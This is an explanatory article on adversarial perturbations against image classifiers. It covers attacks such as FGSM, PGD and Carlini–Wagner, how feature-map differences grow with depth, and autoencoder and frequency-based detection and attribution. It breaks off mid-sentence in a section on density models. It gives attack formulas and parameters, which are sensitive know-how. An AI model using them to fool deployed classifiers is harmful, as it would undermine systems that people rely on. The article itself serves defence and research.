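# Isolating adversarial perturbations with autoencoders on a network's feature maps

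## What does it mean to isolate an adversarial perturbation?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a neural network's input, computed to make the network give a wrong output. The best-studied case is the image classifier. An attacker takes a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and changes its pixels too faintly for a person to notice, but enough to change the label. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses essentially their definition. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls any attempt to produce such inputs an "evasion attack".

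An adversarial image x′ is the sum of a clean image x and a perturbation δ. Isolating the perturbation means recovering δ, or the changes it causes inside the network, from x′ alone. Subtracting x from x′ would give δ, but a defender normally doesn't have x. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, so the missing information has to come from general knowledge of what clean images or perturbations look like. Autoencoders, which are networks that compress an input and rebuild it, can supply either kind of knowledge.

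An adversarial perturbation differs from ordinary noise in that it is computed to make a network err. Szegedy and colleagues tested both on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale where black and white are one unit apart, made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Computed perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. They also found that an adversarial example computed on one network often fools another with a different design or different training data. The network under attack may therefore differ from the victim model, which is the model the attacker used to compute the perturbation.

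### Limits on size

Attackers keep δ small by one of two common measures, the L∞ norm or the L2 norm. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines both on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm, or Euclidean length, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it allows a large change in a few places if the rest of the image stays nearly the same.

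A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. Suppose an attacker changes every value by 8/255, which is eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image file. The perturbation's L∞ norm is then 0.031, and its Euclidean length is 0.031 × √150,528, or about 12. A uniform mid-grey image, with every value at 0.5, has a length of about 194, so the perturbation is about 6% as long as the image. Few people would see it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (*Adversarial examples in the physical world*, 2016) kept most of their experiments to changes of at most 16/255 because people perceive these as slight noise, if at all.

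A purely linear model shows most clearly how a small perturbation can have a large effect. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) works through this case. Such a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the products. If the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, each change increases the sum, which rises by εmn in total, where m is the average size of a weight. For the image above, that is about 4,700 times m. If the signs were chosen at random, the changes would mostly cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical shift would be εm√n, or only about 12 times m. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

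### The attacks

Their fast gradient sign method, FGSM, applies this idea to a real network in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its output is, for parameters θ, image x and correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction to change each pixel value to increase the loss. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign and moves every pixel value by the same amount, ε.

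Kurakin and colleagues introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats this step many times with a small step size. After each step, it clips the image so that no value differs from the original by more than ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is more general. It projects the result of each step back into whatever set of changes the attacker allows, and it usually starts from a random point in that set. The library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) therefore implements BIM as PGD under the L∞ limit without the random start.

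Because PGD starts from a random point, the same image, network and attack can produce many unrelated perturbations, so the clean image alone does not determine δ. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD on the same images from many starting points. The resulting perturbations gave similar loss values, but the angles between them were close to 90°.

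DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack search for a perturbation just large enough to change the label, with no fixed limit on its size. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), treats the boundaries between classes as flat near the current image and steps straight to the nearest one. It then recomputes the approximation and repeats until the label changes. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, its perturbations had 0.19% and 0.27% of the image's length on the two networks tested, compared with 4.7% and 3.5% for FGSM. On the mid-grey image above, DeepFool's perturbations would have a length of 0.4 to 0.5. Spread evenly, that is about a third of one brightness level per value or less, which would be lost to rounding when the image is saved to a file.

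Carlini and Wagner minimise a sum of two terms, the size of δ and a penalty that disappears once the network gives the label the attacker has chosen:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

A search over the constant c finds the smallest value at which the attack still succeeds. A confidence setting, κ, keeps the penalty active until the chosen label's score exceeds every other by κ, so a higher κ produces a more confident error but requires a larger change. The perturbations are small enough that rounding pixels to whole brightness levels can undo the attack. When this happens, the method repairs the attack by adjusting one pixel at a time.

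### Feature maps

Between the image and the label, a convolutional network computes a series of intermediate arrays. Each layer has a set of filters, small grids of learned weights, which it slides across its input. At every position the layer multiplies the filter by the patch beneath it, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function. In the notation of *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026), filter k turns a greyscale image X into

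Y⁽ᵏ⁾ᵢⱼ = σ( Σᵤ Σᵥ F⁽ᵏ⁾ᵤᵥ Xᵢ₊ᵤ₋₁,ⱼ₊ᵥ₋₁ + b⁽ᵏ⁾ )

where F⁽ᵏ⁾ holds the filter's weights, b⁽ᵏ⁾ is a constant and σ is the nonlinear function, most often one that replaces negative numbers with zero (ReLU). The result is a grid that is high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. A layer with 64 filters yields 64 such grids, or channels, and the stack of them is the input to the next layer. Strictly, each grid is a feature map, but the name commonly covers the whole stack as well. As *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, most popular designs add channels and reduce the height and width from layer to layer, so deep feature maps describe an image coarsely in space but along many dimensions.

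If φ(x) is the feature map of image x at some layer, the feature-level perturbation at that layer is φ(x′) − φ(x). This generally differs from φ(δ) because φ is nonlinear. For example, if an attack raises the input sum of a ReLU unit by 0.2 and the sum was −0.3 before, the unit outputs zero both times. If the sum was 0.1, the output rises by the full 0.2. The same δ therefore produces different feature-level perturbations in different images. That may favour working with pixels, but the feature-level perturbation tends to grow with depth, while δ is tiny by design.

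### Two ways to use an autoencoder

An autoencoder has two parts. An encoder E turns the input z into a code, usually much smaller than z, and a decoder D turns the code back into an array of the original size. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the reconstruction error, summed over the training data:

Σ ‖z − D(E(z))‖²

An autoencoder that copied every input perfectly would be useless. The textbook chapter *Autoencoders* stresses that designers deliberately restrict these networks so that they copy only approximately, and only inputs that resemble the training data. An autoencoder with a narrow code has to rely on regularities in its training data, so it distorts inputs that lack them.

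An autoencoder trained only on clean data can detect that distortion. In *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020) trained one autoencoder for each of several layers of a classifier, using only the feature maps of normal images, and left the classifier unchanged. They interpreted the reconstruction error as a distance from the region where normal feature maps lie. Such an autoencoder can be trained without knowing any attack in advance.

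It does not quite isolate the perturbation, though. Let z be the clean feature map and z′ the adversarial one. What the autoencoder fails to rebuild is

z′ − D(E(z′)) = (z′ − z) + (z − D(E(z′)))

The first bracket is the feature-level perturbation. The second is zero only if the autoencoder rebuilds the clean map exactly from the attacked one, and its training doesn't directly reward that. In practice, the remainder mixes the perturbation with ordinary detail lost in the autoencoder's narrow code. An unusual but unattacked photograph can also leave a large remainder, and an autoencoder that copies its input too well will rebuild the perturbation and leave no remainder.

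A perturbation extractor learns the perturbation itself. Guo, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Attribution of Adversarial Attacks via Multi-Task Learning*, fed an autoencoder the feature maps of adversarial images and trained it on pairs, with the loss

average of ( z′ − D(E(z′)) − z )²

The training loss is smallest when D(E(z′)) equals z′ − z. The network still has an encoder, a code and a decoder, but it should output only the perturbation instead of a copy of its input. It needs the clean counterpart z during training, but afterward it estimates the perturbation from z′ alone.

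This method requires generating attacks for the training pairs, and the autoencoder may not produce a sensible output for a perturbation unlike those it was trained on. When several perturbations could explain the same attacked feature map, the output that minimises the squared loss is their average, which may resemble none of them.

The original papers use the word "latent" in two senses. Guo and colleagues call the classifier's feature maps a "latent representation", whereas Wójcik and colleagues use "latent space" for the space that contains the autoencoder's code. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) likewise uses "latent feature representation" for the code. An autoencoder on feature maps involves both the feature maps and a code, so a phrase like "detection in latent space" can refer to either.

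### Detection, attribution and removal

Detection needs only one score per input, higher for attacked inputs than for clean ones. The usual measure of a detector's quality is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it scores a random attacked input above a random clean one. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC does not depend on an alarm threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare but can make them look better than they would be in use. A detector with a very high AUROC may still need a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of clean inputs. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, that threshold yields about a hundred false alarms for each real attack.

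Attack attribution means working out how an adversarial example was made. Guo and colleagues divide the task into identifying three things: the attack algorithm, the victim model and the setting that controls the attack's strength, such as ε or κ. In *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) treat attribution as a standard classification problem, with a class for each algorithm and its parameters. They reached 85.05% accuracy using JPEG compression to obtain a fingerprint of the attack. They hope the risk of being traced would deter attackers, but this may be optimistic because the method identifies a tool rather than the person using it, and many of these tools are public.

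A classifier that attributes attacks can also detect them if it has a class for clean images. The classifier in *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (2021) has such a class, and it recognised 86.4% of clean images as clean. Fainter attacks are harder to tell apart. The classifier correctly labelled 76.2% of FGSM images made with a step size of 1, compared with 99.9% of PGD images made with 16 steps of size 3.

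In machine learning, "attribution" more often has an unrelated meaning, which is scoring the parts of an input by how much they contributed to the output. Both senses can appear in the same literature. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022) is about recovering perturbations, but its "attribution-level" test concerns which regions of the image mattered to the classifier.

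Removing a perturbation requires the most accurate estimate. The defender subtracts the estimate from the image, or from a feature map partway through the network, hoping to restore the correct label. The 2022 work does this on images with a denoiser, a network trained to output a cleaned picture. It checks both how close the estimate is in pixels and whether the classifier's predictions match those on the original images. Closeness in pixels does not guarantee the correct label. If an estimate captures nine tenths of the perturbation of length 12 in the earlier example, the remaining tenth has a length of 1.2, more than twice what DeepFool would need on an image of that size. Whether the remainder still fools the classifier depends on its direction, which a pixel-by-pixel error does not measure. The same estimate could still be good enough to detect an attack or to tell FGSM from PGD.

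## Why does the difference between clean and adversarial feature maps grow with depth?

An attack that changes a label with a faint perturbation has to turn a small difference in pixels into a large difference in the network's output, so the difference must grow somewhere in between. Researchers run a clean image and its adversarial version through the same network and measure the difference between their feature maps at each layer. In several of the image classifiers tested, this difference is larger near the output than near the input. Whether it grows steadily is less clear, because results vary with the network and the measure used.

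### Layer-by-layer measurements

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, expressed the gap at layer l as a fraction of the clean feature map:

Eₗ = ‖φₗ(x′) − φₗ(x)‖ / ‖φₗ(x)‖

The bars stand for the sum of absolute values. Liao and colleagues averaged Eₗ over 30 adversarial images in Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They made the images with a four-step version of FGSM, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, run against three networks at once. For comparison, they also measured images with added Gaussian noise. The gap for adversarial images grew through the layers and ended far above the gap for noisy images. They called this the "error amplification effect".

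They also measured images that denoisers had tried to clean. One denoiser, trained to restore the original pixels, left a much smaller perturbation than the attack's, but what remained grew through the layers until it nearly matched the full adversarial gap. Another, trained to restore the network's output, left more pixel noise than the attack itself, yet the gap at the last layer was close to the one random noise produces. The sample was only thirty images, but this reversal is hard to explain unless a perturbation's direction matters more than its size.

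Chen, Li and colleagues ran a larger test in *A Data-driven Adversarial Examples Recognition Framework via Adversarial Feature Genomes* (2022, first released as a preprint in 2018) and renamed the effect "Adversarial Feature Separability". They took 200 images from each of 100 ImageNet classes and attacked the network InceptionV1 with FGSM and BIM. At each layer they measured the Euclidean distance between the clean and adversarial feature maps, as well as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how the activation values in each channel are distributed. Both measures rose with depth for both attacks. For images with random noise, the gap stayed small throughout.

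The noisy images had kept their original labels, whereas an adversarial example normally counts as one only if its label changes. A wide gap near the output is therefore almost guaranteed for the attacks and unlikely for the noise. The experiment's main contribution is to show that the gap widened from layer to layer instead of appearing all at once at the end. Algebra alone would not have established this, because each ReLU can erase part of the difference, as Chen and colleagues pointed out, so the gap could in principle shrink between layers.

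In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) used PGD to attack ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, changing each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels out of 256. They then looked at feature maps from the middle of the network. In one example, the attack made the network classify a digital clock as a "space heater". The feature map for the clean photograph was active mainly where the picture had meaningful content, while the map for the adversarial one was also active across irrelevant regions. Xie and colleagues noted that the attacker's limit applies only to pixels and that nothing restricts how far the features may move. They found this feature noise easy to see but hard to measure, because changing a network's design or training tends to change the scale of all its features.

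Guo and colleagues plotted the mean squared and mean absolute difference between clean and adversarial feature maps across the convolutional blocks of ResNet101. Both rose with depth, which is one reason they fed their autoencoder feature maps instead of images. But neither measure is relative to the size of the clean activations, so part of the rise could come from larger activations in deeper blocks.

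### How layers stretch a perturbation

Close to a given image, each layer acts almost like a fixed matrix, called its Jacobian. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the Jacobians of successive layers, a small perturbation δ arrives at layer L as roughly

φ_L(x′) − φ_L(x) ≈ A_L ⋯ A₂ A₁ δ

A matrix lengthens vectors that point in some directions and shortens others. Its singular vectors give these directions, and its singular values are the factors by which it scales vectors along them. How much a perturbation grows therefore depends on its direction.

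Suppose three identical linear layers each work on 100 dimensions. Each multiplies one direction by 3 and every other direction by 0.5. A perturbation of length 1 that lies along the stretched direction has length 27 after three layers. A random perturbation of the same length has, on average, only a hundredth of its squared length in that direction. Its typical length at the end is

√(0.01 × 27² + 0.99 × 0.125²) ≈ 2.7

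| After layer | Aligned perturbation | Random perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 27 | 2.7 |

The random perturbation shrinks at first because most of it lies in directions that the layers shorten. By the third layer, nearly all of what remains lies along the stretched direction, so it grows almost as fast as the aligned perturbation. With more layers, the aligned perturbation would stay 10 times as large as the random one, a ratio equal to the square root of the number of dimensions. Real images have far more dimensions. With 150,528 dimensions and the same gains, the random perturbation would shrink to about 0.14 after three layers, while the aligned one would still grow to 27.

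An attack finds the stretched directions without searching for them explicitly. FGSM and PGD follow the gradient of the loss, and the gradient reaches the pixels by passing backward through the same matrices:

∇ₓJ = A₁ᵀ A₂ᵀ ⋯ A_Lᵀ g

where g is the gradient at layer L. Directions that the layers stretch on the way up therefore count for more in the gradient. Taking only the sign, as FGSM does, loses some of this alignment but not most of it. If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, the cosine between the gradient and its sign is about 0.8. The gradient also depends on g, so the attack favours directions that both grow and affect the label. A change that grew enormously but left the loss alone would be of no use to the attacker, and the gap at any one layer is usually smaller than the largest that a perturbation of that size could cause.

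In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) tested this by starting with the stretched directions and checking whether they make good attacks. They computed a generalised kind of singular vector for the Jacobians of hidden layers and used these vectors as universal perturbations, which are single patterns that an attacker can add to any image. With a pattern computed from only 64 images, they changed the predicted label on more than 60% of a set of 50,000. Random directions do far worse. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), random vectors of a fixed length fooled the classifier on only 10% of the validation images.

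*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) measured the alignment directly, as the cosine between adversarial perturbations and the direction that the whole network stretches most, over 2,000 test images. Adversarial perturbations aligned with that direction better than random ones did. The alignment weakened as the perturbations got larger, since a single matrix describes the network well only close to the image. It was also weaker in normally trained networks than in networks trained on adversarial examples. The linear account thus fits small perturbations best and is only a rough guide for an attack at 16/255.

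### What the Lipschitz bound allows

A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between any two inputs. If layer i has constant Kᵢ, then the whole stack obeys

‖φ_L(x′) − φ_L(x)‖ ≤ K₁ K₂ ⋯ K_L ‖x′ − x‖

*Adversarial Detection without Model Information* (2022) gives the bound in this product form for convolutional, pooling and activation layers. Depth could matter so much because the constants multiply. Ten layers, each with a constant of 2, allow the gap to grow about a thousandfold.

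But the bound is only an upper limit, and a perturbation can grow much less or even shrink. In the three-layer example, each constant is 3 and the product is 27. The aligned perturbation reaches that limit, the random one grows to 2.7, and one with no component along the stretched direction shrinks to an eighth of its length.

There may be no perturbation that reaches the ceiling. Suppose each of the three layers stretches a different direction, at right angles to the other two. The product is still 27, but when one layer triples a perturbation, the other two each halve it, so the largest possible factor is 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and every perturbation shrinks. Computed bounds for real networks can be similarly loose. In *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), a constant computed from local Lipschitz constants was about a thousand times larger than the one observed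 in practice. The local constants also held only in a small neighbourhood of each image. An average describes typical behaviour better, and *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (2022) proposes the susceptibility ratio, the geometric mean of the growth over many inputs.

Measuring the difference before and after a layer gives a lower bound on the layer's Lipschitz constant. If the layer turns a difference of length 1 into a difference of length 5, its constant must be at least 5. Measurements can therefore show that growth occurs, which the Lipschitz upper bound alone cannot do.

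Small weights don't guarantee that the difference stays small, either. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) proved in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that the Lipschitz constant of a network with batch normalisation can grow exponentially with depth, even if its weight matrices only rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. The growth comes from batch normalisation, a common step that rescales each feature by its size across a batch of inputs. If a feature is almost zero across the batch, dividing it by its tiny size amplifies a trace of noise to the size of a normal signal. Their proof uses two almost identical inputs, one of which has a faint component in a direction the other lacks. Over many layers, normalisation brings that component up to normal size in the first input, while it stays at zero in the second.

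In their experiments on three sets of small images, perturbations that introduced directions missing from the original image reduced accuracy much more than equally strong perturbations confined to directions already present, as predicted. In one case, barely visible random noise made a network misread a handwritten 5, while much stronger noise confined to existing directions did not. This conflicts with the idea that networks ignore random noise, which the Inception measurements seem to support, but the networks differ, so both results may be right. The theorem also differs from ordinary use because it normalises over the current batch, whereas a deployed classifier usually applies averages stored during training, which makes the step a fixed rescaling of each feature.

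### Correcting for layer size and activation scale

The raw distance between clean and adversarial feature maps depends partly on layer size, which is unrelated to the attack. Differences in layer size can therefore hide growth with depth or create the appearance of it. If every activation changes by 0.1, the Euclidean distance is about 90 in a layer with 112 × 112 positions and 64 channels, but about 32 in a deeper layer with 7 × 7 positions and 2,048 channels, because the deeper layer has an eighth as many values.

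The other problem is that the measured distance depends on each layer's scale. Doubling all the weights and biases of one ReLU layer and halving the next layer's weights leaves the network's output unchanged but doubles the distance measured between the two layers. In an extreme case, the random-weight model in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, the distance between two nearby inputs grows by a factor of about √d per layer for d dimensions, or √(d/2) with ReLU. For 100 dimensions, those factors are about 10 and 7. But the activations grow at the same rate, so the distance hardly changes relative to the magnitude of the activations.

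Liao and colleagues' ratio Eₗ corrects for both problems and still rose with depth on Inception v3, but a similar ratio did not keep rising on other networks. In *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis framework*, Khalooei, Homayounpour and Amirmazlaghani (2022) used nearly the same ratio, with Euclidean length in place of absolute values, on four networks: a small fully connected network for two-dimensional points, a small convolutional network for MNIST, and two large networks, VGG-19 and WideResNet, for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. In all four, the ratio peaked in one of the first three layers with weights. Adversarial perturbations produced higher ratios than random noise, and PGD produced much higher ones than FGSM. On a VGG network, however, the curves for attacks and for random noise rose and fell at similar layers. The shape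 of the curve may therefore depend more on the network than on the attack, even when its height depends on the attack.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, which they revised in 2026, looked at the growth from each layer to the next instead of the gap itself. They first divided the squared distance at layer k by the number of values in the layer, Dₖ:

dₖ = ‖φₖ(x′) − φₖ(x)‖² / Dₖ

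The amplification Aₖ is dₖ₊₁ divided by dₖ, with a small constant added to prevent division by zero. To set a benign bound for each transition, they computed Aₖ for images they had randomly cropped, flipped or covered with noise, and took the mean plus three standard deviations. Then they attacked four networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-11 and VGG-13) on each of three datasets, using FGSM, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks.

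Yun and colleagues concluded that attacks often cause a few large jumps instead of uniform growth, and they built a detector on this "few large shifts" hypothesis. At least one transition exceeded its bound in 87.5% of attacked pairs, compared with 3.6% of benign pairs. The rate was 99.9% for PGD and 93.9% for FGSM, but about 80% for AutoAttack and 76% for Carlini–Wagner. On average, the largest Aₖ made up 70% of the sum over all transitions, ranging from 51% to 90% across the twelve combinations of network and dataset. They describe this pattern as dependent on the setting, not universal.

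The location of the largest jump supports that caution:

| Dataset | ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 | VGG-11 and VGG-13 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Last features to class scores | Last features to class scores |
| CIFAR-100 | Third to fourth block | Fourth to fifth block |
| ImageNet | Third to fourth block | Input to first block |

On CIFAR-10, the largest jump most often came at the final step, where any successful attack must produce a difference. An autoencoder on the feature maps would come before that step and miss the jump. On ImageNet, the two VGG networks amplified the perturbation most in their first block, similar to the early peaks that Khalooei and colleagues found.

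The 87.5% figure is more reliable than the 70% figure because each transition has its own benign bound, so a layer with unusually large activations affects both sides of the comparison. However, flips and crops change most pixels by a lot, so they start with a large d₀ and have less room to grow than a faint attack. Random noise is a fairer comparison, but the bound combines it with flips and crops.

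The 70% share has no such correction for scale, so a step into a layer with large activations tends to dominate it. Adding ratios is also an odd way to apportion growth that multiplies. If one of eight transitions has a ratio of 33 and the other seven have a ratio of 2, the largest accounts for 70% of the sum. But the seven small ones together multiply the squared gap by 128, while the large one multiplies it by 33. The average therefore fits either a single dominant jump or a large jump on top of substantial growth elsewhere.

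### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each one as a vector, called a token. Its layers update every token using information from the others. An extra token, the class token, collects the information used to choose a label. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) compares class tokens for 500 pairs of clean and adversarial images in ViT-B, a standard 12-layer model. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and ignores their lengths, so activation scale does not affect it directly.

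In layers 0 to 2, the clean and adversarial tokens were very similar. They drifted apart gradually in layers 3 to 8 and then sharply in layers 9 to 11. A perturbation that grows at the same rate in every layer can produce this pattern, because cosine similarity barely changes while the perturbation is small. The pattern therefore doesn't show that the last layers amplify the perturbation most. For example, suppose the perturbation is at right angles to the clean token, starts at 2% of the token's length and grows by 50% in every layer. The cosine similarity is then 0.999 at layer 2, 0.89 at layer 8 and 0.50 at layer 11.

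The pattern of change across layers might also depend on the attack. Islam and colleagues used one that moves an image's final class token toward that of a different image, so it optimises for a sharp late change. Their count of "adversarial neurons", which rank among the most important for the attacked image but not for the clean one, also doesn't fully fit a pattern of steady growth. When the top 2% of neurons were counted as important, the adversarial share of these peaked at 60–70% in the later layers and then fell sharply at the end.

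The gap also depended on which part of a layer they measured. Each transformer layer computes an update and adds it to its input through a residual connection. The updates diverged strongly between clean and adversarial images, while the sums stayed more similar even in late layers. The sum also includes what earlier layers contributed, so a badly disturbed update may make up only part of it. Two studies of the same transformer could therefore report quite different gaps at the same depth if one measured the updates and the other measured the sums.

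Growth with depth is not by itself a sign of an attack, because errors that nobody optimised to mislead the model can also grow in transformers. *Later Is Better* (2026) measured how a trained vision transformer amplifies the errors caused by dropping or merging tokens to save computation. Errors introduced in early layers grew more because they passed through more layers. If a change in the input data raises every layer's stretch by 10%, the upper limit on growth rises by a factor of 1.1 for an error with one layer ahead of it, and by about 2.9 for an error with eleven. The actual increase again depends on whether the stretched directions of successive layers align.

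### Where the susceptibility lies

The layer where clean and adversarial feature maps differ most is not necessarily the one that makes the network vulnerable. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) looked for the vulnerable layers by retraining networks in parts. They divided VGG and ResNet classifiers into six modules, reset some of them, and retrained only those on adversarial examples (adversarial training), while the rest kept their original weights. They then attacked the resulting networks with 200 steps of PGD.

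On CIFAR-10, retraining the early modules made the network much more robust, but retraining only the late ones did not. In the reverse experiment, retraining the first two modules of a robust network on ordinary images removed its robustness but hardly changed its accuracy on clean images. In ResNet-18, the benefit levelled off after the first seven layers. With ImageNet's larger images, the middle modules mattered as well.

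In two-dimensional plots of ResNet-50's feature vectors, the distributions for clean and adversarial images already differed substantially after the first block and hardly overlapped after the fourth. Such plots can exaggerate how far apart groups are, though three different plotting methods gave consistent results. On this evidence, the early layers can be susceptible to the perturbation even though the difference keeps growing in later ones. The first layers respond to the perturbation with feature vectors that clean images don't produce, and the later layers, which never learned to handle such vectors, move them further from the normal ones. Retraining the later layers didn't help, which suggests that they aren't the only cause.

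Training partly determines how much the gap grows. In Siddiqui and Breuel's adversarially trained networks, the clean and adversarial distributions nearly matched in both early and late blocks, although some attacks still succeeded. They warned that detection methods designed for undefended networks fail on such models. Training can also make the gap grow more. *Adversarial Detection without Model Information* describes a detector network trained layer by layer to separate clean inputs from adversarial ones. The detector's Lipschitz constant increased exponentially as the separation increased, but barely rose in two other networks.

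## Is a perturbation easier to model in feature maps than in pixels?

Guo and colleagues ran their autoencoder on feature maps for two reasons. First, they argued that image content, or "background information", doesn't help to identify an attack, so an autoencoder on pixels would use its limited code on irrelevant content. Feature maps leave out much of this content. Second, the perturbation is larger in feature maps than in pixels. Wójcik and colleagues similarly claimed that detection should be easier in the hidden layers, because attacked inputs should differ from normal data more clearly there than in the image.

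The argument about wasted code is weaker for Guo and colleagues' extractor, which outputs only the perturbation. Its code doesn't need to hold the content, even if it runs on pixels. The content still makes its task harder, because the extractor receives the content and perturbation already added together.

### Signal and content

Suppose that one number in an attacked input is y = c + p, where c is content and p is perturbation. Let both follow bell curves around zero, independently of each other, with variances S and D. The estimate of p with the smallest average squared error is then

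p̂ = D/(D + S) · y

Its error has variance DS/(D + S), so it recovers a fraction D/(D + S) of the perturbation's variance. This fraction is about 1% when S is 1 and D is 0.01, and 50% when both are 1. No autoencoder can do better in this model, however large it is.

Only the ratio of D to S matters, so a perturbation's growth with depth helps only if it grows more than the content does. The relative gap that Liao and colleagues measured is close to this ratio but not identical, because it divides by the size of the clean activations, while S is their variance. An activation that is 100 for every clean image is large but has zero variance, so an extractor can subtract it.

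The model treats each number separately, so it understates how well a perturbation can be estimated from pixels. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, while many perturbations vary sharply from one pixel to the next. Suppose four neighbouring pixels share the same clean value, again with variance 1, and each receives an independent perturbation of variance 0.01. The differences between the pixels then come entirely from the perturbation. An estimator that compares the pixels recovers 75% of the perturbation's variance, missing only the part common to all four, while one that uses one pixel at a time recovers 1%.

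Real photographs aren't that smooth, but simple detectors can exploit the same kind of structure. In *SpectralDefense* (2021), Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues used a Fourier transform to split CIFAR-10 images into patterns ranging from coarse to fine, then trained a linear classifier on the strength of each pattern, without using the network under attack. Its AUROC was 99.7% for FGSM and about 98% for BIM and PGD, all with changes of at most 0.03 per pixel value. For DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, whose perturbations are much smaller, it was only 61% and 56%. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) likewise found that changes that seem randomly placed in the image are strong and well localised in its frequency spectrum.

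Harder and colleagues concluded that the middle frequencies matter most. For BIM, the lowest- and highest-numbered quarters of the coefficients gave AUROCs of 54% and 59%, while each quarter in between gave about 98%. But in their printed formula, the highest-numbered coefficients mirror the lowest, so both ends describe coarse patterns and the middle describes the finest detail. Unless they reordered the coefficients first, their result is what the smoothness argument predicts.

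The assumption that content and perturbation are independent is also wrong, since an attack computes the perturbation from the image. Harder and colleagues see this dependence as one reason perturbations are hard to recognise in pixels. It could also help a defender. FGSM always produces the same perturbation for a given image, label and network, so a good estimate of the content narrows down the possible perturbations.

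### What feature maps cannot add

A network computes its feature maps from the attacked image and nothing else, so they can't contain more information about the attack than the image does. Information theory calls this the data-processing inequality:

I(A; φ(x′)) ≤ I(A; x′)

Here A is any fact about the attack, such as the method used, and I is mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. An ideal estimator with unlimited training data would therefore do at least as well on pixels as on feature maps. Any advantage of feature maps would come from making the information easier to find for an autoencoder of limited size, trained on limited data.

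The three-layer example from the previous section, in which each layer triples one of 100 directions and halves the rest, shows how this can happen. Suppose the content has variance 1 in every direction, and the attack puts its whole perturbation, also with variance 1, along the stretched direction. One estimator of the perturbation has learned which direction contains it. Another multiplies its whole input by a single constant, so the share it recovers is the perturbation's total variance divided by the input's.

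| Input to the estimator | Knows the direction | Uses one constant |
|---|---|---|
| Original input | 50% | 1% |
| After layer 1 | 50% | 21% |
| After layer 2 | 50% | 48% |
| After layer 3 | 50% | 50% |

The layers never improve the best possible result, because they stretch the content along that direction as much as they stretch the perturbation. But they shrink everything else, and after three layers the crude estimator does about as well as the informed one.

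A real classifier stretches different directions for different images, so an extractor working on pixels would have to learn far more than one direction. A pretrained network already provides much of that knowledge, though it may not perfectly match the network under attack. Guo and colleagues computed their attacks on five networks but took their ImageNet feature maps from a ResNet101, which was not one of the five.

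Layers can also destroy information. Average pooling, a common step in convolutional networks, replaces each small block of values with its mean. In the four-pixel block above, the content passes through unchanged, while the perturbation's variance falls from 0.01 to 0.0025. Pooling removes the differences between pixels that made 75% of the perturbation recoverable, and an estimator can recover only 0.25% of what remains. *Adversarial Examples Detection beyond Image Space* (2021) gives this loss of information as the reason its detector has no average pooling in its early layers. The paper compares detecting adversarial examples to steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in images.

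This loss may matter more for attribution than for detection. FGSM's uniform step of ε is easy to see in δ, but each layer blurs it by mixing neighbouring values. In a separate part of their system, Guo and colleagues combined early feature maps with late ones to help identify the attack's strength setting, reasoning that early layers capture more local detail.

### Evidence from density models

For the claim that feature maps work better than raw images, Guo and colleagues cite a study of normalizing flows. A flow is an invertible network f that turns data into a simple bell-curve distribution, which makes it possible to calculate the probability density of any input:

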